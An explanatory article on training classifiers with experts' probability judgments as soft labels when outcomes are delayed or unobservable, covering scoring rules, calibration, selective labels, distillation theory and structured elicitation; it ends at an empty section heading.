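# Training AI on expert probability judgments when outcomes are unavailable or delayed

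## Expert probabilities as training labels

Supervised learning trains a model on cases paired with labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give. A label usually records what happened. When the outcome is not yet known, or never will be, developers can use an expert's probability as the label instead. Medical researchers do this with physicians' estimates. The method works to the extent that the experts' probabilities are accurate, which is often hard to check without outcomes.

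Suppose a physician examines a patient in March and puts the chance of an autoimmune disease at 70%. The diagnosis won't be settled until autumn, but the hospital wants to train a diagnostic model in April. The *outcome* is whether the patient has the disease, written as 1 if so and 0 if not. The physician's 0.7 is an *elicited probability*, a person's stated probability that a claim is or will prove true. The hospital could round it to 1 and train on that as a *hard label*, a target that names a single class. Or it could keep 0.7 as a *soft label*, a target that is a probability or, with more than two classes, a distribution over them. Rounding would give this patient the same label as one whose physician is certain of the disease.

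### Beliefs, vote shares and model outputs

De Vries and Thierens (2024), in *Learning with Confidence*, define a soft label as a probability distribution over the classes. The term doesn't specify where the distribution came from, and their methods work with soft labels from any source. This is convenient for fitting a model, but anyone who wants to know what the model has learned also needs to know the source of its labels.

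A physician's estimate that a patient has a 0.7 chance of having a disease is one person's belief about a fact. The University of Pittsburgh's *Cost-effective labeling of data* project trained classifiers on labels of this kind and found that the classifiers needed fewer labelled cases.

The vote share for an answer is the fraction of annotators who chose it, and it can differ greatly from the probability that any of them gave that answer. The average belief is the mean of those probabilities. The two are guaranteed to match only if every annotator is certain. In an example from *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), each annotator is 51% sure that an image shows one thing and 49% sure that it shows another. All of them vote for the first, so its vote share is 100%, while the average belief in it is 51%.

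The inferred probability can also be higher than the share of experts who vote yes. *Training a classifier with a probabilistic data set* (Carpenter, 2023) describes five dentists who look at an X-ray, three of whom (60%) see a cavity. A statistical model that accounts for the dentists' accuracy and biases might infer an 85% chance of a cavity, because the three who see one can provide much stronger evidence than the two who don't. This happens, for instance, if the dentists judge independently, each detects half of all cavities and wrongly reports one in 10% of sound teeth, and 13% of such teeth have a cavity.

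Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that where annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of something else. This is persuasive for the politeness of a request, one of their test cases, because politeness is mostly a matter of how people take it. The argument does not carry over to diagnosis, because a patient either has a tumour or does not, even when a panel splits 60–40.

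Professional forecasters have also mixed up the two quantities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the AI experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. It then reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out the error. A panellist who is sure that 23% of colleagues will pick "rapid" and that most will pick "moderate" would answer 23% for "rapid", while giving almost no chance that "rapid" becomes the panel's verdict. The institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

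The last common source of soft labels is another model. In *Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models*, researchers trained 1,000 neural networks to classify cancer pathology reports, averaged their predictions for each report, and trained a single network on the averages, a method called distillation. These averages have the same form as a physician's probabilities, but they reflect whatever the 1,000 networks learned from their own labels, including mistakes.

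### What a model learns from a soft label

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a target q and a prediction p, both of them chances of disease, the loss on one case is

L(q, p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

With a hard label of 1, the second term vanishes and the loss is minimized by pushing p to 1. With the physician's q = 0.7 and a prediction of p = 0.6, the loss is 0.7 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 0.916 = 0.632. At p = 0.7 the loss is 0.611, which is the entropy of the target. This entropy reflects the uncertainty in the label itself, so training cannot reduce it. The other 0.02 or so of the loss at p = 0.6 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the target and is zero when they match. The loss is lowest at p = q because its slope, (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it.

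A model receives only a patient's recorded features, so it must give the same prediction for all patients with the same features. Suppose three such patients have the labels 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Because the loss is linear in the label q, their average loss equals the loss for a single label at their mean, so the best prediction for all three is 0.7. Given enough data and flexibility, a model trained on soft labels therefore predicts the average label for each combination of features.

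A model trained on outcomes learns the frequency of disease among similar patients. If 50 out of 100 similar patients turn out to be ill, the best prediction is 0.5. If physicians gave those same patients a 70% probability on average, a model trained on the physicians' estimates learns to predict 0.7, and the error does not show up in its training loss. The two targets coincide if the experts' average matches the frequency of disease within every group the model can distinguish. Being right on average across all patients is not enough. For example, if physicians say 60% for men and 40% for women when the true figures are the reverse, their overall average is correct in a clinic with equal numbers of men and women, but their estimates are too high for men and too low for women.

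Soft labels are still attractive because a good physician's estimate may be closer to a patient's true chances than a single outcome, which can only be 1 or 0. The same loss also works for reward models, which learn to score another model's outputs from the probability that a person prefers one output to another.

### Scoring probabilities against outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, researchers can use them to score both the experts and the model. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. If the patient in the example turns out to have the disease, the physician's 70% has a Brier score of 0.09 and a logarithmic score of 0.357. If not, the scores are 0.49 and 1.204.

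Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means people get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The table shows the expected scores of a physician who believes the probability is 70% and considers reporting something else. It includes absolute error, the distance between the probability and the outcome, for contrast.

| Reported probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected absolute error |
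|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.220 | 0.632 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.34 |

Absolute error rewards exaggeration, since the physician would do best by reporting 100%. The logarithmic column repeats the figures from the training example because cross-entropy with a target q is the expected logarithmic score of someone who believes the probability is q and reports p. The two proper rules differ mainly in how heavily they penalize misplaced certainty. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score.

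A single score combines two qualities, and a forecaster can have one without the other. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a physician is well calibrated, about 70% of the patients given a 70% probability of disease have it. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that come true than to cases that do not. It is usually measured by the AUC (also AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a clinic where 30% of patients are ill, a physician who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. A colleague who gives 2% to every ill patient and 1% to every healthy patient has an AUC of 1, but those probabilities are too poorly calibrated to act on.

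In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict recovery after cardiac arrest. On patients with known outcomes, two of the networks had almost the same AUC, 0.882 and 0.884, but their Brier scores were 0.116 and 0.407. Predicting 50% for every patient would have scored 0.25. The network with the higher, and so worse, Brier score was trained with heavy weight on expert probabilities for other patients and on observed poor outcomes, and it predicted too low a chance of recovery even for patients who went on to recover.

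Errors in the labels themselves are either noise or bias. *Noise* varies from case to case or person to person and averages out. If a patient's true chance is 50% and four physicians say 35%, 45%, 55% and 65%, their mean is right. *Bias* goes in the same direction across similar cases. If the four physicians say 65%, 70%, 70% and 75%, their mean is 70%, and adding forty more with the same training would not bring it closer to 50%. De Vries and Thierens simulate four biases that psychologists have found in people's probability judgments: numbers that are too high, too low, too extreme or too close to 50%. At the greatest strength they test, the bias toward high numbers turns a true 50% into 80%, and the bias toward extreme numbers turns 75% into 90% and 25% into 10%.

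### Late, selected and unobservable outcomes

How well expert probabilities can be checked against outcomes depends on why the outcomes are missing. Sometimes they are only delayed. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a system that emailed physicians as they ordered a genetic test and recorded their estimates of the chance of a pathogenic result before the laboratory had one. Other outcomes can take much longer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Such a question can resolve "yes" at any time before the deadline, but it can resolve "no" only when the deadline passes. If a developer trains on the questions resolved so far, all those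 with future deadlines will therefore have the answer "yes."

In other settings, someone's decision determines which cases ever have an observed outcome. Statisticians call these outcomes selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the standard example of bail, where a court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if the defendant is released before it.

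A model trained only on patients whom doctors chose to test can perform badly on untested patients. For *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms from patients whose doctors had sent them for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the coronary arteries. Among such patients, the models predicted well who would need a stent or bypass, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the AUCs for death or another major cardiac event within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478. This is worse than guessing, because the models tended to give higher risk scores to patients who did not go on to have such an event.

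The explanation is that some heart disease does not show on an ECG. Suppose 5% of patients with a normal-looking ECG have such disease, and that doctors, going by symptoms and blood tests, catheterise 80% of them but only 5% of the others. Then 46% of the catheterised patients with a normal ECG are ill, compared with 1% of those who were not catheterised. A model trained only on the ECGs of catheterised patients therefore learns to associate a normal ECG with high risk. The two AUC ranges refer to different events, and a cardiac event within 30 days is an imperfect stand-in for missed disease, so the comparison alone would not prove the point. But Schubert and colleagues also reproduced the reversal in a simulation where the model estimated risk among tested patients perfectly, and its AUC among the untested still fell to 0.38.

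Experts can estimate a probability for a patient who was never tested, so their labels can cover the whole population. But physicians learn much of what they know from tested patients, so their estimates may have some of the same distortion.

Finally, some outcomes can never be observed. Doctors often withdraw life support from a comatose patient after cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery. The patient dies, and nobody learns whether continued treatment would have helped. Of the 2,497 patients that Shen and colleagues studied, 1,429 had no usable outcome, either for this reason or because organ failure or a second arrest came first. Recording all these deaths as failures to recover would teach a model when doctors tend to withdraw life support. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), an earlier study of the same problem, warns that one dataset can support several models that look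 equally good on the usual performance measures, which for cardiac arrest cover only patients whose outcomes were observed.

Shen and colleagues instead used labels from *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), in which 38 specialists estimated the chance that each patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive had treatment continued. In 64% of cases at least one specialist put the chance at 1% or more, and in 48% the specialists who reviewed the case disagreed about whether it was that high. Elmer and colleagues also included 30 patients who had recovered, concealing the outcome from the specialists, and the median answer for them was "more likely than not". So the specialists can recognise a patient who is clearly going to wake up. But no data exist to show whether one in twenty of the patients they give a 5% chance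 would wake, which is what matters for training.

Cause-of-death statistics have the same gap on a much larger scale. About half of all deaths worldwide go uncertified, according to *An integrated approach to processing WHO-2016 verbal autopsy data*, and health agencies estimate the causes from interviews about the dead person's symptoms. InterVA, a computer model, makes these estimates using Bayes' theorem and the probability of each symptom given each cause. Panels of experts supplied those probabilities for an earlier version, according to *Performance of InterVA for assigning causes of death to verbal autopsies*.

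## When an expert's probability teaches more than an outcome

A physician's estimate can be closer to one patient's true chances than the outcome is. Over many similar patients, however, the outcomes average out to the true rate, while any bias in the physician's estimates remains. Expert labels therefore have the advantage when there are few similar cases.

### The break-even point

Take n patients who look the same to a model and who each have the same true probability p of disease. The model learns the average of their labels. If the labels are outcomes, the average is right in expectation and only chance makes it miss. Its expected squared error is its variance:

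error with outcomes = p(1 − p) / n

Now suppose that each patient has an expert label instead, equal to p plus a bias b plus independent noise with standard deviation s. Averaging shrinks the noise and leaves the bias alone:

error with expert labels = b² + s² / n

With p = 0.3, one outcome has an expected squared error of 0.21. One expert label with b = 0.05 and s = 0.15 has an error of 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025, so it is worth 8.4 outcomes. Setting the two errors equal gives the number of cases at which outcomes catch up:

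n = (p(1 − p) − s²) / b²

For this expert, the break-even point is 0.1875 / 0.0025 = 75 cases. Doubling the bias to 0.10 divides the break-even point by four, to about 19 cases. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in percentage points.

| Similar cases | Outcomes | Expert labels, bias of 5 points | Expert labels, bias of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8 | 15.8 | 18.0 |
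| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 11.1 |
| 19 | 10.5 | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| 75 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 10.1 |
| 300 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 10.0 |

If expert labels have a bias of 0.05, even an unlimited number of them leaves a squared error of 0.0025, the same as 84 outcomes would give. With a bias of 0.10, the labels can match at most 21 outcomes. The first few labels provide most of the benefit, since ten labels with the smaller bias already match 44 outcomes. A hospital with 10,000 labels with a bias of 0.05 for one kind of patient would do better to train on them than on 60 outcomes, but not if it had 100 outcomes.

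In these formulas, n is the number of similar cases, which may be small even in a large dataset. If 10,000 patients fall evenly into 500 types that the model treats separately, n is only 20 for each type. Most models share information between types, which raises the effective n. For example, in a linear model with d coefficients fitted to N cases by least squares, the average variance of the predictions is about p(1 − p)d / N, so N/d takes the place of n.

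### What the calculation assumes

The assumption most likely to fail is that the labels' errors are independent. Physicians who trained at the same school or read the same misleading scan tend to err in the same direction. If the errors of any two labels have a correlation of 0.2, a fifth of the noise variance never averages out. The error with unlimited labels then rises from 0.0025 to 0.007, which 30 outcomes would be enough to match, and the break-even point drops from 75 cases to 27. When a single physician labels every case, her personal leaning biases the model, even if it would cancel out across the profession.

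The calculation also assumes that the available outcomes are representative of the group. When doctors choose whom to test, the average outcome can have its own bias, and expert labels can then remain more informative than outcomes at any sample size.

A five-point bias matters more when the event is rare. For a disease with a true rate of 2%, with the same bias and expert noise of five points, outcomes become as informative as the expert's probabilities after only about seven cases. Nearly all outcomes of rare events are 0, so they vary little, and using an expert's probabilities instead removes less variance. The number of cases at which this happens in a real project therefore depends heavily on the size of its experts' biases, which the next section discusses.

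Expert labels that are unbiased and have independent errors are never worse than the same number of outcomes. A label between 0 and 1 with mean p has a variance of at most p(1 − p), which is the variance of an outcome. The label's variance is lower if the expert ever gives an answer other than 0 or 1.

### The exact condition for a sound target

The break-even calculation treats one group of similar cases at a time, but a model learns about many groups at once, and the bias can differ between them. Write X for what the model sees about a case, Y for the outcome, Q for the expert's probability and E[Y | X] for the average outcome among cases with the same inputs. Given enough data and flexibility, a model learns the same thing from the expert's labels as from outcomes exactly when

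E[Q − Y | X = x] = 0 for every x.

In words, the expert's error must average zero for every kind of input the model can distinguish.

An expert can be calibrated overall and still give the wrong probabilities for particular groups. Suppose she says 70% for every patient in two equally large groups, whose true rates are 60% and 80%. Across both groups, 70% of patients have the disease, so she is perfectly calibrated. But a model trained on her labels also predicts 70% for everyone and ignores the difference between the groups. More of her labels would reinforce this mistake, whereas a hundred outcomes from each group would usually be enough to reveal it.

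Calibration is not necessary either. Suppose 70% of the patients in a group are ill, and another expert gives a probability of 50% for a random half of them and 90% for the rest. He is badly calibrated, because 70% of the patients are ill in both halves. But his labels average 70%, so a model trained on them learns 70%.

An expert does meet the condition if she is calibrated and also uses everything the model sees. "Uses everything" means here that, given her number, the model's inputs provide no further information about the outcome. The argument takes two steps. Since she is calibrated, 90% of all the patients to whom she gives 90% are ill. Because the model's inputs add nothing to her number, the same must hold among patients of any one type: of those to whom she gives 90%, 90% are ill. Averaging over all the numbers that she gives to patients of that type then yields the type's true rate.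 In symbols:

E[Y | Q, X] = E[Y | Q] = Q, and therefore E[Q | X] = E[Y | X].

The physician may know more than the model. Suppose the model has only blood results, while the physician also examines the patient. Among patients with identical blood results, she gives 90% to the half who look unwell and 50% to the others, and both probabilities are correct. The model learns 70%, the correct probability given only the blood results. The random expert gave these same labels, and although hers vary because of what she saw in the examination rather than at random, a model without access to the examination learns the same thing from both.

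Expert estimates can cause problems as labels when the model's inputs include information the expert did not use. If physicians give their estimates before a laboratory result arrives, and a developer later adds that result to the model's inputs, the model cannot learn from those estimates what the result adds to the information the physicians had. An extra input can also lead the model to learn errors that would otherwise cancel out. For example, a clinic's physicians might give estimates that are too high on Mondays and too low on Fridays. If these errors balance within each type of patient, they do not harm a model without the day of the week as an input, but a model with that input will learn the pattern.

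A model that only has to name the right class can tolerate much worse labels. *Learning From Biased Soft Labels* (2023) shows that learning is possible whenever two quantities add up to less than 1. The first is the share of cases in which the true class is missing from the few classes that the soft label ranks highest. The second is a limit on how often a wrong class appears there alongside the true one. With two classes, an expert who turns every 60% into 90% and every 40% into 10% still gives the likelier class the higher probability. Such labels would be good enough for sorting images, but they would mislead a doctor who treats only patients whose risk is above 80%.

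### True probabilities as low-variance targets

Much of the theory of soft labels comes from research on distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the probabilities of a "teacher" model. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) explains why distillation works by comparing two ways to estimate a model's expected loss on new cases. Training on outcomes uses the loss for one randomly drawn label per case, while training on true probabilities averages the loss over all possible labels, weighted by their probabilities. Both estimates are right on average, but Menon and colleagues prove that the variance with true probabilities is never higher. It is equal only if the model's loss on each case would be the same under every label that could occur.

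Suppose a patient has a true 30% chance of disease and the model predicts 60%. If the label is the outcome, the loss is 0.511 if the patient is ill and 0.916 if not. If the label is 0.3, the loss is always 0.795, the average of those two losses weighted by their probabilities. If the model instead predicts 50%, the loss is 0.693 whatever the outcome, so the soft label doesn't reduce its variance. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that the reduction in variance follows directly from the law of total variance. Part of the variance in the loss comes from which patients are sampled and part from the randomness of their outcomes, and using true probabilities as labels removes the second part.

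Menon and colleagues generated artificial data from two overlapping groups, so they could calculate the true probability for every case. They trained logistic regression models on 5 to 500 cases, with 100 trials at each size. When cases were few, models trained on the true probabilities were noticeably more accurate than models trained on outcomes, and the gap narrowed as the number of cases grew.

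No teacher knows the true probabilities, so Menon and colleagues also bound the error of training with an imperfect teacher. Their bound has a variance term that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of cases and a term for the teacher's distance from the true probabilities, which does not shrink. This is the same trade-off as in b² + s²/n, except in how random errors behave. Independent slips by many physicians average out, but a teacher network's random errors come from its own training and can affect every label it produces, so more labels from the same network do not remove them. *Why distillation helps* (2020), an earlier version of the work, concludes that distillation should help when the loss from the teacher's errors is smaller than the loss from learning with few outcomes. The result is an upper bound, possibly a loose one, so it cannot supply a specific break-even number.

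This implies that a good teacher is one whose probabilities are close to the true ones, which is different from naming the right class most often. Menon and colleagues tested this by distorting the true probabilities in their artificial data without moving any across 50%, so every teacher had the same accuracy. The strongest distortions turned a true 70% into about 95% in one direction and almost exactly 50% in the other. The students learned best from the undistorted probabilities and did worse the further the distortion went in either direction.

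The same thing happened with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. Teacher networks became steadily more accurate as depth increased from 8 to 56 layers, but their probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. This suggests choosing human experts by their Brier or logarithmic scores on past cases rather than by how often their leading diagnosis was correct.

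### Several opinions against one confirmed label

Many datasets contain experts' verdicts but not their probabilities. In *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, Ahfock and McLachlan (2021) calculate how useful such verdicts are for training. They begin with an idealised annotator who calls a lesion malignant with a probability equal to its true probability of being malignant. This annotator mislabels lesions with a 30% chance of malignancy 42% of the time, and those with a 95% chance 9.5% of the time. Yet the annotator's labels are statistically as good for training as the true ones, because among lesions with the same features, the proportion the annotator calls malignant matches the proportion that are malignant.

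Label noise can be harmless when the errors concentrate on hard cases, where the true outcomes are themselves unpredictable. A developer can produce labels with this kind of noise from any soft label by randomly drawing 1 with the stated probability and 0 otherwise. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares training on these draws with training on the soft labels themselves and finds that both minimise the same loss in expectation. The draws only make each training step noisier, and the extra noise grows with the disagreement among annotators. Rounding a soft label, for example from 0.3 to 0, does change what the model learns.

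Real annotators don't know the true probabilities. Ahfock and McLachlan therefore suppose that m annotators vote according to an imperfect probability for each case, which varies around the true one. A number α₀ measures how close it tends to be. For logistic regression on a large dataset, they show that the m votes per case are worth

m(1 + α₀) / (m + α₀)

true labels. When α₀ is close to 0, the annotators all give the same answer and their votes together are worth one true label. When α₀ is very large, m votes are worth nearly m true labels, since each vote is a fresh draw from the true probability.

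They fitted this model to the verdicts of seven clinicians who judged from 76 colonoscopy videos whether a lesion was benign or malignant. They estimated α₀ at 5.5, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 11.7. By the formula, the seven verdicts are then worth about 3.6 confirmed labels, and adding more clinicians could never raise the value above 6.5. Under the model, if one clinician could state the probability behind the votes, it would be worth the full 6.5, because the votes are only random draws from it.

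Gains were smaller in a second test, where Ahfock and McLachlan simulated annotators for a breast cancer dataset and trained on 50 cases. True labels gave an error rate of 13.3%, and votes from ten annotators with α₀ = 10 lowered it to 8.7%. By this measure the votes were worth 2.3 true labels, compared with 5.5 by the formula. They suspect that part of the gap comes from imprecise estimates of the error rates.

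A more basic reason the formula is optimistic is that it assumes difficulty is the only cause of error and the expected vote share equals the true probability for every input. The second assumption is the zero-error condition again, so the model excludes bias. It also implies that clinicians who see a lesion with a 30% chance of malignancy call it malignant 30% of the time. If they all named the more likely diagnosis, as people usually do when asked for a verdict, the vote share for malignancy would be 0. The formula also can never give a value below one true label, and it treats errors on similar cases as independent. Ahfock and McLachlan acknowledge both of these limits and cite evidence that several noisy labels can be worth less than one true label.

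### What the theory of 2026 adds

Recent work distinguishes faster training from a better final model, two benefits that earlier accounts tended to conflate. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) study a teacher that sees more about each case than the student does. They prove that in generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, the student ends up with the same coefficients whether it trains on outcomes or on the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's probabilities still make training more efficient because they remove the variance of outcomes around their true probabilities, and this advantage is largest where outcomes are hard to predict. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models, where students with a teacher needed fewer training steps to reach a given loss, especially on text whose next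 word was uncertain.

When few outcomes are available, a physician's labels can improve the final model as well as speed up training. On a fixed dataset, the teacher in the proof learns from the same outcomes as the student would, so it has no other evidence to pass on. A physician, however, brings experience from thousands of patients who are not in the dataset.

An ideal case shows most clearly how much outside knowledge could help. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) considers a logistic model that has the correct form and trains on true probabilities. If there are more cases than inputs, and no input is a linear combination of the others, minimizing the training loss recovers the true coefficients exactly. With ten inputs, eleven cases are enough. Each probability fixes the log-odds of one case, giving a linear equation in the coefficients,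 and ten independent equations determine ten coefficients. Training on outcomes leaves some error at any sample size, as does training on probabilities with even a little noise.

*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) examines how noisy probability labels can be before outcomes become the better choice. It studies stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a model after each case or small batch. Training on outcomes keeps changing even a perfect model, because a patient with a 30% risk has a label of 0 or 1. With true probabilities, the model stops changing once it is right. Noisy probabilities still work better than outcomes if their noise is below a threshold that depends on the data and the model. With two classes whose probabilities add up to 1, they work better when s² is below p(1 − p), as in the break-even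 formula. The analysis assumes that the noise averages zero, so its results don't cover biased experts.

Their experiments on CIFAR-100 add to the evidence that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its value. They replaced ordinary teacher networks with Bayesian ones, which average over many plausible settings of the network and tend to be better calibrated. In one pairing, the Bayesian teacher was only 0.26 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one, but its student was 4.27 points more accurate than the ordinary teacher's student.

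Developers who have some outcomes can also train on both sources by adding the loss on the teacher's labels (here, the expert's), weighted by λ, to the loss on outcomes. In their review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that λ should vary with how reliable the teacher is for each input. The break-even example implies that λ should also fall as cases accumulate. If every patient has both an outcome and an expert label with b = 0.05 and s = 0.15, and the errors of the two are independent, the best λ is the outcomes' expected squared error divided by the experts'. This ratio is 4.4 for ten similar patients, 1 for 75 and 0.08 for 1,000. At 75 patients, an equal mix has half the expected squared error of either source alone. But choosing λ this way requires an estimate of the experts' bias, which expert labels alone cannot provide.

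In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) analyse a student model that learns to match a teacher with a fixed bias, when the student's mix of cases differs from the teacher's. For a standard class of regression models, they prove that the student's error stays above a constant however many cases it sees. Their alternative uses the teacher to predict the student's errors on cases with known outcomes, then corrects the student step by step. This achieves the best possible rate of improvement, even with the same biased teacher. Because the method needs outcomes and a teacher that can be refitted at every round, it is better suited to a model as the teacher than to a panel of physicians.

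Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the damage depends on the student as well as the supervisor. For squared error and a common type of linear student, they prove that the student inherits only the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest errors follow a pattern the student can represent. Similarly, the value of the physicians who err by day of the week changes when the day is added to the model's inputs, because the model can then learn their errors.

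Li and Cai also prove that comparing supervisors cannot settle which of them to trust. Disagreement reveals how their errors differ, but not the errors they all share. They construct two possible worlds in which each of two supervisors gives the same answers in both, and only the truth differs. In one world, a student model trained on the first supervisor's answers does better than that supervisor, and in the other it does worse. Without known outcomes, any method for telling whether the student does better or worse will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. A limited number of known outcomes can resolve the question, and the number needed depends on how much about the supervisors' errors remains unknown, not on the size of the student model.

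## Asking experts for probabilities and the errors in their answers

The size of an expert's bias depends partly on how the organisers ask for probabilities. A vague question, a missing base rate or a coarse answer scale can push a whole set of labels in one direction, and careful organisers can prevent much of this. Other errors come from the way people judge chances. Experts correct these slowly, if at all, by making many forecasts and learning the outcomes soon afterwards.

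### An elicitation step by step

The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne asks small groups of researchers to estimate the probability that a published social science finding will hold up when another team repeats the study. Repeating a study is expensive, so most of these questions will never have an outcome. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) describe the project's procedure, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*. In the project's first phase, participants assessed 3,000 claims in 18 months, and their answers served as a benchmark for software that predicts replication.

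The protocol depends on a clear question. "Will this finding replicate?" might mean that the new study finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction, or an effect of about the same size. Someone who expects a real but smaller effect could reasonably answer 80% on the first reading and 30% on the second. The repliCATS platform therefore defines terms such as "successful replication", and participants write down how they interpreted them. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that some ambiguity may remain. A medical question such as "Will this patient recover?" also needs a date, a standard of recovery and, for a patient on life support, the condition that treatment continues.

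Participants also have to separate the probability that a study will replicate from their general opinion of it. A badly designed study can still replicate, for example when its two measures overlap so much that they are bound to correlate. The form has separate questions for such opinions, including ones about clarity, plausibility and importance.

Organisers can also show experts the base rate, or how often the event happens in similar cases. *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan* asked 25 intensive-care physicians how common a fungal pneumonia is among patients with weakened immune systems and acute respiratory failure. Their answers were typically 16 percentage points too high, and the five physicians with a record of expertise in the disease overestimated it too. After the researchers presented their data, the typical overestimate fell to 2 points. The physicians had just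 seen the right answer, so the result doesn't show how well they would apply it to a new patient. But it suggests that much of the original error came from missing information, which is easy to supply.

Each repliCATS participant then reads the paper and answers alone, giving a lower bound, then an upper bound, then a best estimate. The bounds are meant to make people think of reasons they might be wrong, although Fraser and colleagues cite evidence both for and against this order. A classifier for a yes-or-no outcome needs only the best estimate as its target. The bounds can at most help a developer decide how much weight to give the label.

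Next, the members of the group, usually four to seven people with a facilitator, see each other's numbers and reasons and discuss them. Everyone then gives a second private answer, and the organisers combine these with a formula, so the members don't have to agree. According to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, the protocol includes safeguards against anchoring, where an early number pulls later ones toward it, and against one member dominating the discussion. In the project's workshops, the whole process took just under 30 minutes per claim on average.

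In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), 88 beginners changed their estimates and confidence significantly more after discussion than 98 experienced participants did. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues had 76 people in eight groups use the protocol remotely to forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. They compared the forecasts with what later happened and report that the protocol improved judgements.

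Discussion has a drawback for training, however, because people who have talked to each other tend to share errors. If the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the average of n answers is as noisy as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five answers are therefore equivalent to 2.8 independent answers if the correlation is 0.2, but only 1.5 if discussion raises it to 0.6. The revised answers may still be better, since discussion can correct a misreading that several people shared, but a developer can't compare the rounds before and after discussion unless someone kept both. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset includes every participant's answers from both rounds for about 4,000 claims.

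### What each answer format loses

A single probability fully answers a yes-or-no question. When there are more than two possibilities, a complete answer is a distribution that gives the probability of each, such as 60% bacterial pneumonia, 25% viral pneumonia, 10% heart failure and 5% something else. Asking experts for the full distribution preserves the most information but takes the most time.

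If an expert reports only a top guess and its probability of 60%, the developer doesn't learn how the expert would divide the other 40%. Dividing it evenly among the remaining options would lower viral pneumonia from 25% to 13% and raise "something else" from 5% to 13%.

Rating scales are quick, but someone has to decide what probability each step stands for. Suppose the lowest of five steps covers everything from 0 to 20%, and the developer records it as 10%. Every label for a disease with a true rate of 2% is then eight percentage points too high, even if the experts know the true rate exactly. About three outcomes would be as informative as any number of these labels, according to the break-even formula.

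People also use the same verbal phrase to mean different probabilities. Some American weather forecasters used "chance" of rain to mean 50%, while others used it for less than 20%. A developer who converts every "chance" to the same number will therefore misstate what some forecasters meant.

A plain diagnosis also depends on who gives it. In Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, most physicians appeared to treat a patient as having pneumonia once they put the probability above a personal threshold, and these thresholds differed widely. Two physicians who both give a patient a 40% chance of pneumonia could therefore record opposite diagnoses.

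The format may affect how accurate the probabilities are. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, studied four experienced forecasters in Denver. Two of them named temperature ranges that they thought had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the next high or low. The ranges contained it 45.5% and 73.5% of the time. The other two gave probabilities for ranges of fixed width, 5°F and 9°F, around their best guess. Their probabilities averaged 60% and 80%, but the temperature fell inside the ranges only 46% and 66% of the time. With two people per format, the difference may partly reflect the individuals, but soft labels resemble the format with the larger errors, since the expert gives a probability for a fixed statement.

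### Probabilities from individual annotators

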